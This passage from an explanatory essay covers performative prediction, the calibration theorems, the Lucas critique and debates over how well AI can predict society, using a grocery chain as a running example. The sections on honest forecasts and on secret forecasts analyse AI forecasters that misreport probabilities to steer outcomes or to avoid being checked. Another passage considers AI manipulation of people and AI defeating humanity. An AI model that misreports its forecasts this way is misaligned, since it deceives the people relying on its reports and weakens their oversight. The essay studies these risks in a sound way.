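Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave the subject its current mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, meaning that the frequency of each kind of case and outcome doesn't change. Their framework instead uses a distribution map, which gives for each predictor f the distribution D(f) that results from deploying f. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a loop in which developers fit a model to data and the model's use then changes the data.

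A predictor is performatively stable if no alternative has a lower error on the data that this predictor produces. It is performatively optimal if no alternative would have a lower error on the data that the alternative itself would produce.

Suppose the grocery chain publishes the probability p that eggs will sell out this week. A high forecast makes people stock up, so the true probability is 0.3 + 0.5p. The stable forecast is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the chain forecasts a sellout with certainty, eggs sell out 80% of the time and the average score is 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. This forecast is optimal because it makes the outcome less uncertain, even though it overstates the true probability by 20 percentage points.

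Stability matters to anyone who keeps refitting a model to new data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts action against the disease and so looks wrong in hindsight. If the modeller then updates the forecast, people may react differently and make the update wrong too. In the car park example, suppose the chain announces 0.8, then each time announces the true probability that its last announcement produced. Its next announcements are 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 and 0.539, and they approach 0.5 because each error is 0.6 times the size of the last. If shoppers reacted more strongly, so that the true probability was 1 − p, the announcements would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

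The chain can check from its own records whether a forecast is stable. Optimality is harder to check because, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains, it depends on the data that other predictors would have produced. A chain that always announced a 60% chance that eggs would sell out could confirm that they did so 60% of the time, but it couldn't tell from those records that announcing a 100% chance would have earned a better score.

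### How a forecaster can stay calibrated

Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however the public responds to them, even if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden jump in the response. Each case has features x, such as a patient's age and smoking history. The forecaster announces a forecast p, which may be chosen partly at random. The outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way, as long as y stays within a bounded range.

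The forecasts must pass a set of tests. Each test c assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of features and forecast, and the forecasts pass if their weighted errors nearly cancel out:

|E[c(x, p) · (y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c.

Perdomo calls this performative multicalibration. If the only test gives every case a weight of 1, the forecasts need only match the outcomes on average, which is all that the 1954 articles required. Suppose the chain has equal numbers of new and regular customers, and half of the new customers and 10% of the regular ones will leave. If the chain gives everyone a 30% chance of leaving, its forecasts pass this test because 30% is the overall average. The error shows up in a test that gives new customers a weight of 1 and regular customers a weight of 0, where the average weighted error is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

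The proof begins with a seemingly harder task, in which the forecaster faces an opponent. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule that turns features into a forecast, and the opponent sees the rule before choosing both the case and the outcome. The forecaster can't prevent individual errors, but it can stop them from adding up.

If the only test weights every case equally, a crude method is enough to pass it. The forecaster keeps a running total of its errors, each measured as the outcome minus the forecast. When the total is zero or more, it forecasts 1, so the next error can't be positive. When the total is negative, it forecasts 0, so the next error can't be negative. The total therefore stays within 1 of zero, and after 1,000 rounds the average error is at most 0.001 in either direction.

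For larger sets of tests, Perdomo uses an algorithm called K29. It weights each past error by how similar that case and forecast are to the current ones, and looks for a forecast that makes the weighted total zero. If there isn't one, it forecasts 0 or 1, whichever will push the total back towards zero. Whatever the outcome, the new error doesn't reinforce the old ones, so the square of the accumulated error grows by at most a fixed amount per round. After n rounds, the accumulated error is at most proportional to √n, and the average error is at most proportional to 1/√n.

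This method works even when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in how people respond, because it works even against an opponent who sees each forecast and picks the worst possible outcome. A public that follows any fixed rule can't do more damage than that opponent. Nearly all earlier theorems on finding stable forecasts assumed that small changes in a forecast have small effects. Perdomo notes that this assumption ruled out common situations, such as school counsellors giving extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

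The last step turns the n rounds into a single predictor. The forecaster now faces ordinary cases instead of an opponent, and it keeps the rule it used in each round. For every new case, it picks one of these n rules at random and applies it. The expected error of this mixture is the average of the rules' expected errors, which is close to the average error observed during the n rounds. For N tests that vary continuously with the forecast, the error on every test is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

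√(N/n) + 4√((ln N + ln(1/δ))/n).

With 100 tests, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.010 + 0.011 = 0.021. Perdomo explains that no method can improve on the n^(−1/2) rate without further assumptions, because even estimating the frequency of an event that nobody influences requires as much data.

The guarantee is weak for small groups because each test averages over all cases. If a group contains 5% of the customers, a bound of 0.021 allows the forecasts for that group to be wrong by an average of 42 percentage points (0.021/0.05), though the actual error may be much smaller.

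The theorem also assumes that forecasts influence outcomes but not features, the model's inputs. A forecast of heart disease may change a patient's treatment, but it can't change how long the patient has already smoked. But if shoppers learn that the chain sends discounts to customers it expects to lose, some may stay away for two weeks to look as though they are leaving. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* also treats such changes as performative, but Perdomo's theorem doesn't cover them.

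The forecaster also needs many cases drawn from the same population, whose response to forecasts must stay the same throughout. A chain can issue forecasts for thousands of products every week, but it may face a merger inquiry only once. The theorem doesn't contradict Foster and Young's result that rational players may never learn to predict each other, because these tests don't require a forecast to match a player's intentions on a particular day.

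### Calibration and steering

Perdomo then shows that a forecast can pass all these tests and still be useless. His example has no features. The event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecaster announces 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if the forecaster announces more than 0.5. No single announcement is exactly right. But if the forecaster chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it, the event happens half the time, and the forecaster comes as close as desired to passing every test that varies continuously with the forecast.

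But its average Brier score is about 0.25, and its R² is zero, meaning it explains none of the variance. If it had always announced 0, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, giving a score of 0.01. Always announcing 1 would have given the same score. In this example, the calibrated forecaster has essentially the worst score that any announcement can produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) had already shown that methods for finding stable forecasts can lead to the forecast with the largest error on the data that the forecast itself produces.

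Announcing 0 doesn't improve R² either. It gets a better Brier score because it almost eliminates the variation in outcomes, which leaves little to explain. Choosing a forecast because of the outcome it will cause is called steering, and Perdomo argues that a good predictor in such settings has to steer.

Accuracy alone can't determine which outcome a forecaster should steer toward. If the event is a bank failure, announcing a probability of 0 saves the bank and announcing 1 ruins it, but the two forecasts are equally accurate. Perdomo notes that designers can choose a measure of success that rewards particular outcomes as well as accuracy. Steering can also conflict with honesty. The best-scoring forecast about eggs was wrong by 20 percentage points, although both of the best announcements in Perdomo's example are within one point of the truth.

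### Rewarding honest forecasts

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues treat steering as a safety problem for "oracle" AI systems, which would make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals what the forecaster believes after accounting for the effect of announcing it.

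Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster that can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. The Brier score is one example. Another is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule can reward dishonesty when forecasts influence the outcome, even if the influence is mild and there is exactly one honest forecast. If the response to the forecast is smooth and drawn at random from a suitable range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

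In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is then

p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an average Brier score of 0.09, so a system that chose between them by score would have no reason to prefer 10%, even though the bank would then probably avoid a run. The system could get a better score by announcing that a run is certain. The run would then happen 94.6% of the time, and the average score would be 0.054, the best available.

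A forecaster seeking the best score can be substantially dishonest even when its influence is small. With two outcomes and the Brier score, if raising the forecast from 0 to 1 raises the true probability by 20 percentage points, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by 10 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 randomly generated responses to forecasts with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth averaged 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven points and understating another by seven. The simulated responses were linear, so these figures only roughly indicate how large the errors might be in practice.

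For questions with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules can make the error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might have to be offered millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that achieves very small errors has this drawback. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses of a given strength.

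They suggest a training process that treats the current probabilities of the outcomes as given when the system adjusts its forecast, so that the system gets no credit for shifting them. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining this way leads to an honest forecast. In the bank example, a system that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%. Both forecasts are honest, but what happens to the bank depends on the forecast the system had when training began.

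Oesterheld and colleagues find that a prediction market also comes close to an honest forecast if each trader has little weight. Other researchers have proposed asking an oracle only about situations it can't influence, such as one where nobody reads its answer. This removes the incentive to steer the outcome, but the answer may be wrong about what happens once people read it.

### The Lucas critique

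Policymakers face a similar problem even if they never publish a forecast. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economic relationships estimated under one policy can change under another, because people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. According to Perdomo, a central question in this critique is whether predictions can influence events and still be accurate.

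Suppose unemployment is 5% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. The central bank aims for 2% inflation and misses at random, so people expect 2%. In the records, each extra percentage point of inflation then comes with half a point less unemployment. An analyst who relies on this pattern predicts that raising inflation permanently to 6% will reduce unemployment to 3%. This may happen at first, but once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%.

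Because the central bank missed its target at random, the records are as good as an experiment. They correctly measure the effect of surprise inflation, but not what happens once people expect the higher rate. The analyst's mistake is therefore different from that of a hotel manager who thinks high prices attract guests.

The grocery chain could make this mistake after a well-designed trial. If it discounts coffee for one week in randomly chosen stores, sales may rise sharply because shoppers stock up. If it then discounts coffee every month, shoppers may learn to wait for the discount, and sales may rise much less on average than they did in the trial.

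To predict reactions to a new policy, economists can model how people form expectations or look for data from several policies. The critique doesn't determine how much a relation will change, and some reactions may be slow. If most shoppers take a year to notice the new discounts, the trial could remain a good guide for months.

### When the forecast is secret

Keeping a forecast secret stops people from reacting to it directly, but they will still react to any action based on it. Suppose the grocery chain privately predicts that one of its stores will sell very little next month and therefore sends it less stock. The shelves are half empty, so the store sells very little. Nobody outside the company saw the forecast, yet the chain's response helped make it true. If the chain had stocked the store as usual, the same forecast would have been passive.

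Keeping the forecast secret simplifies the calculation, because the chain only has to estimate what will happen if it takes a particular action. It doesn't need a number that stays correct after people hear it. A rival may still infer the forecast from the action, for example if it sees the chain ordering far more stock than usual.

A forecaster can also steer outcomes through secret forecasts if managers use them to choose between actions. Suppose profits have a 60% chance of rising under a new price and a 10% chance under the old one. If the system reports this honestly, the managers choose the new price, and its average Brier score is 0.24. If it instead gives the new price only a 5% chance, the managers keep the old price. The system is then scored only on its honest 10% forecast, for a better average of 0.09. Because the new price is never tried, nobody finds out that the 5% forecast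 was wrong.

Oesterheld and colleagues mention a proposal that the decision maker sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. The grocery chain could sometimes set the price of milk at random, but it would be unlikely to decide that way whether to close half its stores.

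## Arguments from the theorems to limits on AI systems

Several writers have used these theorems, or ideas close to them, to argue that real AI systems will be poor at predicting society. The theorems alone aren't enough to establish this. The writers must also show that the AI system's actual task meets the theorem's conditions and that a rough answer would be useless. Those who conclude that AI will have little advantage over people must also show that people already predict nearly as well as anything could.

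### Errors that computing power cannot remove

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, who argues that exact simulation takes exponentially more work as the world gets more complex, so any predictor has to use a simplified model. The simplifications cause errors that accumulate over the length of the forecast, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation. He concludes that beyond some horizon, forecasts are useless and extra intelligence does little to improve decisions.

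Few people would dispute that predictors have to simplify. The claim that the resources needed grow exponentially resembles the proven result about chaotic systems described earlier, but it is an assumption for social forecasts in general. Errors in a forecast of grocery sales, for example, may level off because people have to eat every week. Lawrence himself thought the limit was probably far above human ability.

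Heninger and Johnson rely on physics instead. Under quantum mechanics, the position and motion of every atom are somewhat uncertain. In a chaotic system this uncertainty can grow until it affects visible events, and from then on those events can't be predicted even with unlimited computing power. This is well established, but it has not been established whether chaos in the brain amplifies atomic uncertainty enough to change what people do. Heninger and Johnson call this question at least partly unsolved, though they think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable.

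An AI system with an exact copy of a person's brain could try to manipulate that person by testing thousands of messages on the copy and sending the one that worked best. If the chaos argument is right, this method would fail because the copy and the person would soon behave differently. AI Impacts suggests that rules of thumb about how people tend to respond might then predict better than a detailed simulation. Such rules are enough for an advertiser who needs to predict only total sales. The chaos argument therefore casts more doubt on AI's ability to control one person precisely for years than on its ability to influence a crowd.

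### The value of intelligence over long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass people in fields such as software engineering, where someone can check each piece of work on its own merits. They argue that extra ability helps less with plans that cover years and involve many people, because the world is so unpredictable that sophisticated forecasts eventually do no better than simple ones. If so, an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one with AI engineers and advisers. Barak and Edelman say they believe these claims but have not proved them.

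As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1.0. Mayors scored 0.6, members of parliament 0.7, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

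The scores have other possible explanations. AI Impacts points out that chief executives may also need qualities such as charisma. If firms have to trade some intelligence for charisma, their leaders will score lower than doctors even if intelligence is just as useful to them. Chief executives with more people to plan for also scored higher, which fits the theory badly because Barak and Edelman treat large numbers of people as one of the things that make intelligence less useful. Chief executives scored 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees, 0.6 at firms with 25 to 249, and 0.85 at the largest firms.

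The data also cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what a much more capable system would achieve. A commenter on the essay added that Barak and Edelman's argument fails if an AI system can find even one kind of long-range plan that gives it a large advantage. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence is worth less in chaotic systems. It concludes that the gap between AI and people may be smaller than one might expect, but that the argument doesn't show that it is close to zero.

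### From rational players to human wants

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes Foster and Young's conclusion that perfectly rational agents sometimes can't learn to predict each other from observed actions. He adds that anticipating what humans want may be even harder in practice, since people are not perfectly rational.

Yampolskiy's extra step is an assumption that Foster and Young's theorem does not prove, and the opposite may be true. Their proof depends on exact rationality, and the rock-paper-scissors experiments showed that less rational players can be easier to predict. The theorem also concerns conflicts like matching pennies, whereas people usually gain when a system that is trying to help them understands what they want, and they can tell it what that is.

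*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its goals. This would limit a rival trying to anticipate the grocery chain's system, but not what the system itself can predict. The standard is also strict, since a beginner who correctly predicts that a grandmaster will win, but not the moves, would fail to meet it.

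### Systems that change what they learned from

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, criticises developers who train AI as if the world did not react to it. Once a system is in use, people change their habits, institutions change their rules, and other companies retrain their algorithms. The more aggressively the system exploits patterns in past data, the more reason others have to behave differently, which destroys the patterns. Trivedi and colleagues call this the self-undermining property.

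Under some conditions, a change that improves a system's results on past data makes its results worse in use. Suppose an AI system sets prices for a grocery chain, and its records suggest that raising prices by another percentage point will earn the chain $50,000 a week, because few shoppers left after earlier increases. This time shoppers are comparing prices, and the increase drives away 1,000 people who were each worth $60 a week to the chain. It loses $60,000 a week from their departure, so the increase leaves it $10,000 a week worse off. If only 500 people leave, it loses $30,000 and is still $20,000 better off.

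The mathematics is sound, but it applies only if other people's reactions cost the system's owner more than the owner gains directly. This has to be checked in each case. In the pricing game described earlier, the rival's reaction helps the chain that raises its prices. The chain earns 8 million if it raises prices alone and 12 million if its rival reacts by raising prices too.

An obvious response is to build a model of the reactions. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this would fail on either of two independent grounds. One is that nobody can know enough to predict the reactions, for which they give three reasons:

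- **Novelty.** Deploying a powerful system on a large scale creates situations that have never existed, so past data can't show how people will respond.
- **Reflexivity.** People who know that a system is predicting them may respond to the prediction. "Meme stock" companies, for example, took advantage of inflated expectations by selling new shares at inflated prices.
- **Combinatorial explosion.** People, institutions and algorithms can behave in too many combinations to model. Developers usually avoid this by treating everyone else as a fixed part of the environment, which ignores the reactions again.

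These difficulties are real, but none shows that useful prediction is impossible. A company can reduce novelty by introducing a system in stages and measuring reactions at each one, though the last stage may still bring surprises. Perdomo's theorem shows that forecasts can stay calibrated even when people respond to them, at least if there are many similar cases. The number of combinations matters less if the forecaster needs only a total or can estimate the answer by sampling. Trivedi and colleagues themselves say the reactions may be "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind".

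Their other argument is about legitimacy, and it would apply even to a system that predicted every reaction perfectly. In an open society, people expect to be able to challenge important decisions, contribute what they know and demand reasons. A system that imposes a decision because it has calculated the result bypasses this. It also has to pursue some objective, and so settles disagreements about values that democracies deliberately leave open. It may change what people want and then count satisfying those new wants as success. Predicting people on a large scale also requires watching them in ways that may breach their trust.

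This is mainly a claim about what a system should be allowed to do, and it puts no limit on how accurately the system can forecast. It rests on political values that not every government shares. But Trivedi and colleagues also make an empirical claim when they argue that people resist, evade or abandon arrangements they consider illegitimate. The Instacart case fits this claim, since a price experiment can measure demand very accurately and still provoke objections from shoppers and officials. A good predictor would have to foresee those objections too.

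### Worst cases, rough answers and small advantages

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen considers nearly every step of a more direct argument from complexity theory questionable or false. According to this argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, and anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small. On this view, the best AI could handle only slightly larger problems than people can and would earn only slightly larger rewards, which would make little difference in the long run.

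A task can be NP-hard without being hard in the cases that matter. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Researchers have found the shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities, and a route at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one for a world tour of 1.9 million cities. Sometimes people can also change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor.

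These examples refute the claim that nobody can solve large NP-hard problems. They don't show that predicting society is equally manageable, because people can change their behaviour while an AI system plans, whereas the cities in a travelling salesman problem stay fixed. Rubinstein proved that even approximate equilibria are hard to find in the worst case, but nobody has proved whether real markets resemble those worst cases.

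Branwen also objects that complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem and, by design, leaves out how fast a machine does each step. An AI system might work a thousand times faster than its competitors. If the number of steps grows as the square of the number of products, that speed lets it handle about 32 times as many products. If the number of steps doubles with each added product, it can handle only ten more. Speed therefore helps much less when growth is exponential than when it is moderate, and approximating the answer or exploiting special structure in the problem is then much more useful than speed.

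The argument's last steps assume that slightly better performance brings only slightly better results. Branwen gives a counterexample from chess. The ratings of the 2016 version of the program Komodo and of Magnus Carlsen at his peak imply that Komodo would score about 94% against him and so win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A grocery chain with a 2% profit margin would increase its profit by half if better forecasts saved it 1% of sales.

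*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports a chess experiment and, in its conclusion, uses it as evidence of diminishing returns. The chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 positions from the middle of games. It picked a top move, as judged by a far deeper search, about as often after examining roughly eight million possible positions as after examining a billion. But the paper also says that a player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games.

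How far such advantages grow outside games is an empirical question. A chess player can't change the rules or borrow the opponent's program halfway through a match, but a grocery chain can buy forecasting software similar to a rival's, and much of the rival's advantage may then disappear.

### Absolute and relative ceilings

These arguments often confuse two limits. An absolute ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach with the available information. A relative ceiling is the most by which an AI system could outperform people. AI Impacts illustrates the difference with three games. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so a machine can't do much better. In chess, machines have beaten the best people since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces, because the ball's motion is chaotic.

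How far an AI system can outperform people at prediction depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. Suppose the best possible forecast of how much each of a grocery chain's shoppers will spend next year has an R² of 0.2. If the chain's analysts reach 0.19, an AI system can add almost nothing. If they reach 0.05, it could explain up to four times as much of the variation in spending, though at least 80% would remain unexplained.

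The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, makes a similar point about complexity. If P and NP differ, that limits every digital computer and plausibly the human brain too. To defeat humanity, machines would need only rules of thumb that were better than ours, even if imperfect, and not fast solutions to every NP problem. Aaronson's reasoning is hard to fault, because a theorem that applies to every algorithm can't by itself show that people and machines perform about equally well. Only evidence can settle whether much better rules of thumb exist for predicting society.

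Critics of the chaos argument object that it would prove people powerless too. If planning requires prediction, and chaos makes much of the world unpredictable, people shouldn't be able to run companies or land on the moon. They do both, so chaos must leave enough regularity for useful plans. This is a good objection to the claim that AI can't achieve much because chaos is common. But it doesn't show how much regularity people have yet to discover, so Barak and Edelman can accept that people plan successfully and still maintain that a more intelligent planner would gain little.

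There is some evidence that most people predict political events less accurately than is possible. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting such events. The best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. The result can't show whether the superforecasters had reached the limit of what anyone could predict. It is also little evidence about forecasts decades ahead, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein consider impossible.

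### Correcting course instead of predicting

Measuring and adjusting can replace much long-range prediction outside chaotic systems too. Branwen cites a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." The wording comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture von Neumann gave on the weather around 1950. Von Neumann was too optimistic about the weather, since people can seed clouds but still can't direct storms. But the approach works well where someone has frequent measurements and an effective means of control.

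Suppose the grocery chain has a sales target, and any gap between sales and the target grows by half every week if the chain does nothing. A $10,000 gap would grow to about $577,000 in ten weeks. If the chain instead changes its prices each week by enough to close 80% of the gap, the remaining 20% grows by half, so the next gap is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 times as large. Without new disturbances, a $10,000 gap would shrink to $3,000 after one week and $900 after two, but in practice new disturbances would keep creating other gaps.

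This works even if the chain is bad at predicting the effect of its prices. If a price change has half the expected effect, it closes 40% of the gap, and the next gap is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as large. If it has twice the expected effect, the chain overshoots by 60%, and the next gap is again 0.9 times as large, in the opposite direction, so the gap shrinks in both cases. The chain still needs some causal knowledge, because it has to know whether a price cut will raise or lower sales.

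The method is little help with actions that are hard to undo, and it fails if the results arrive too late. Trivedi and colleagues note that companies can update AI systems within days, while laws and institutions take months or years to change. A pricing system could make hundreds of adjustments before a competition authority responded to the first. Shoppers who had lost trust in the chain might not return when it lowered its prices. Rivals can also react to the corrections.

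People can also adjust their plans, especially with AI tools that measure results quickly. If most of the benefit comes from frequent measurement, a human manager with such tools may do nearly as well as an autonomous system. Barak and Edelman's conclusion could then be right for many businesses even if their explanation of the Swedish scores is wrong.

### What the theorems mean for the grocery chain

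The theorems are somewhat relevant to predicting the rival's pricing system over the coming months if that system is also learning to predict the chain. With several competitors and thousands of products, computing an exact equilibrium could take too long, and learning systems may never settle into one. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply directly, because the firms' interests are not completely opposed. The theorems are therefore a reason to test any forecast of the rival against its actual behaviour, but they don't show how inaccurate the forecast will be.

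The theorems do not apply to estimating how many shoppers the chain would lose if it raised prices by 5%. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the chain's data, which a randomised trial would improve. The theorems also do not apply to predicting whether the competition authority will open an inquiry, which may be the hardest of the three forecasts because the chain has few similar cases to learn from.

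## Measuring how predictable individuals and crowds are

An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate anyone could be. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that an accuracy of 55% is a striking success for someone predicting share prices from past returns, but would be a terrible result for an astronomer predicting the movement of the Earth. They therefore measure a model's completeness, which is the share of the avoidable error that it removes:

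completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. Suppose this rule gets 60% of people's choices wrong, a model gets 35% wrong, and the best possible predictor gets 30% wrong. The model has removed 25 of the 30 percentage points of avoidable error, so it is 83% complete. Without new information about the people or their situation, its error could fall by at most another 5 percentage points.

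### Estimating the ceiling

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error from experiments in which many people face exactly the same choice. They use part of the data to build a table of the average or most common response to each distinct case, then use the table to predict the rest of the data. If there are enough responses to each case, no other rule with the same information can do noticeably better.

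In one data set, 179 students in Zurich named the guaranteed payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. Predicting that people value a lottery at its average payout gives a mean squared error of 103.8. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, reduces this to 67.4. The lookup table reaches 65.6, so the theory is 95% complete. Nearly all the remaining error cannot be reduced without more information about each student. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and made separate predictions for each group, the table's error on the other lotteries was about 55.

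In another experiment, 471 people tried to imitate a fair coin by writing strings of eight flips. The prediction task was to give a probability for the last flip after seeing the first seven. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The better of two established theories, both of which assume that people switch too often, scored 0.2492. The lookup table scored 0.2441, so the theory was 14% complete.

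People had habits that the theories missed, but those habits make any one flip only slightly easier to predict. The table's forecasts typically differed from 50% by about √(0.25 − 0.2441) = 0.077, so an opponent who guessed from them would be right at most 58% of the time. In matching pennies at a dollar a round, that opponent would win an average of up to 15 cents a round.

A theory can also be nearly complete just because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, based on how well a model can fit invented data. A model that fits real choices well but most invented ones badly has captured something specific about people.

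These ceilings are much harder to estimate outside the laboratory. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that the method does not suit most observational data. A grocery chain never raises its prices twice under identical conditions, so each row of the lookup table would contain a single case. Researchers can instead compare a theory with a flexible machine-learning algorithm, but then a score of 100% means only that the theory predicts as well as the algorithm. A better algorithm or more data might still reduce the error.

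### Choices in simple games

Fudenberg and colleagues also studied 23,137 choices in 486 games where each player had three options and no chance to learn from experience. The researchers' model assumes that some players choose at random, others pick the option that earns the most on average against an opponent who chooses at random, and others reason further. In practice, the model always predicted the second group's choice.

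In the 359 games where no option was always worse than another, this prediction was wrong 49% of the time, compared with 41% for the lookup table. In 175 games where the predicted option was much better than the alternatives against a random opponent, the prediction was wrong 28% of the time, compared with 27% for the table. So how predictable people are depends heavily on which games researchers choose.

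Zhu, Peterson and colleagues tested a much wider range of games with two options per player in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024 preprint, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025). They generated 1,208 games and had people play each from both sides, which gives 2,416 cases. In the preprint, 4,673 Americans recruited online made 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 games, each against a different stranger, and saw no results until the end. Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to 50 cents based on one randomly selected game.

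The models had to predict what share of players would choose each option in games left out of the training data. The typical errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Model | Typical error (percentage points) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict an even split | 30 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 24% |
| One step of reasoning, with noise and risk aversion | 15 | 82% |
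| Several steps, with neural networks adjusting the model to each game | 10 | 97% |
| Neural network alone | 9 | 100% |

Nash equilibrium had a larger error than an even split because its predictions were too extreme. If it predicts that everyone will choose an option and 70% do, it is off by 30 percentage points, while an even split is off by 20. Zhu and colleagues calculated Nash equilibrium's 24% completeness from R² alone, which here seems to be higher when predictions rise and fall with the true shares, even if they are far too extreme.

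The neural network's accuracy serves as an estimate of the unknown upper limit on predictability, and may be close to that limit. About 39 people made a choice in each case, so even a forecaster who knew that exactly 80% of all people would choose an option would typically misjudge the share among those players by about 6 percentage points. By this rough calculation, chance accounts for more than half of the network's squared error. Individual players are harder to predict, since a forecaster who knows only that 80% of people choose an option will still be wrong a fifth of the time.

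To find out what made some games harder, Zhu and colleagues used a rule called quantal response, under which people usually but not always choose the better option. If option A is worth D points more to a player than option B, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−ηD)),

where η measures how closely choices follow payoffs. With D = 5 and η = 0.2, 73% of players choose A. With η = 0.05, only 56% do.

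Older theories use the same η for every game. When Zhu and colleagues let a neural network set η for each game, the completeness of the one-step model rose from 82% to 91%. Choices followed payoffs less closely when the players' best possible payoffs were unequal, when payoffs varied widely, or when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. They followed payoffs more closely when one equilibrium gave both players the most they could earn. A small set of such features explained about a third of the variation in η.

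Zhu and colleagues combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new players. People took longer over the more complex games and felt less sure of their choices, though both correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24. A network trained only on the first experiment predicted choices in the new games as accurately as in the old ones. Complexity makes an individual's choice harder to predict, but a network can still predict how a group will divide, because it can learn that choices split more evenly in complex games.

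Every game in the study had at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The study therefore left out conflicts such as matching pennies and the inspection game, where each player has most reason to be unpredictable. The new games also came from the same generator as the old ones, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar situations.

The players had almost nothing at stake and couldn't consult anyone or build a reputation. A rival supermarket deciding whether to match a price rise has advisers, sales data and a long history with the chain. It might be easier or harder to predict than these players, so the experiment doesn't set an upper limit on how predictable such organisations are.

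### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, set out to predict human behaviour across many kinds of psychological experiment with a single model. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of experimental data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the project, acknowledges that Centaur does remarkably well on a benchmark that Binz and colleagues devised, and that the model seems to predict the decisions of some participants in the test data well.

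The critique's concerns are theoretical. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and treat its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it resembles the human mind in some deeper way. Accurate prediction is weak evidence for this, because different processes can produce the same choices. A lookup table can predict the cases it contains as well as any rule, but it explains nothing and can't predict any others.

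A forecaster who only wants accurate predictions doesn't need to know how Centaur produces them if the situation is familiar. But patterns learned from past experiments may not hold in a new situation, so tests on new kinds of task are more informative than tests on new participants in old tasks.

### The Music Lab experiment

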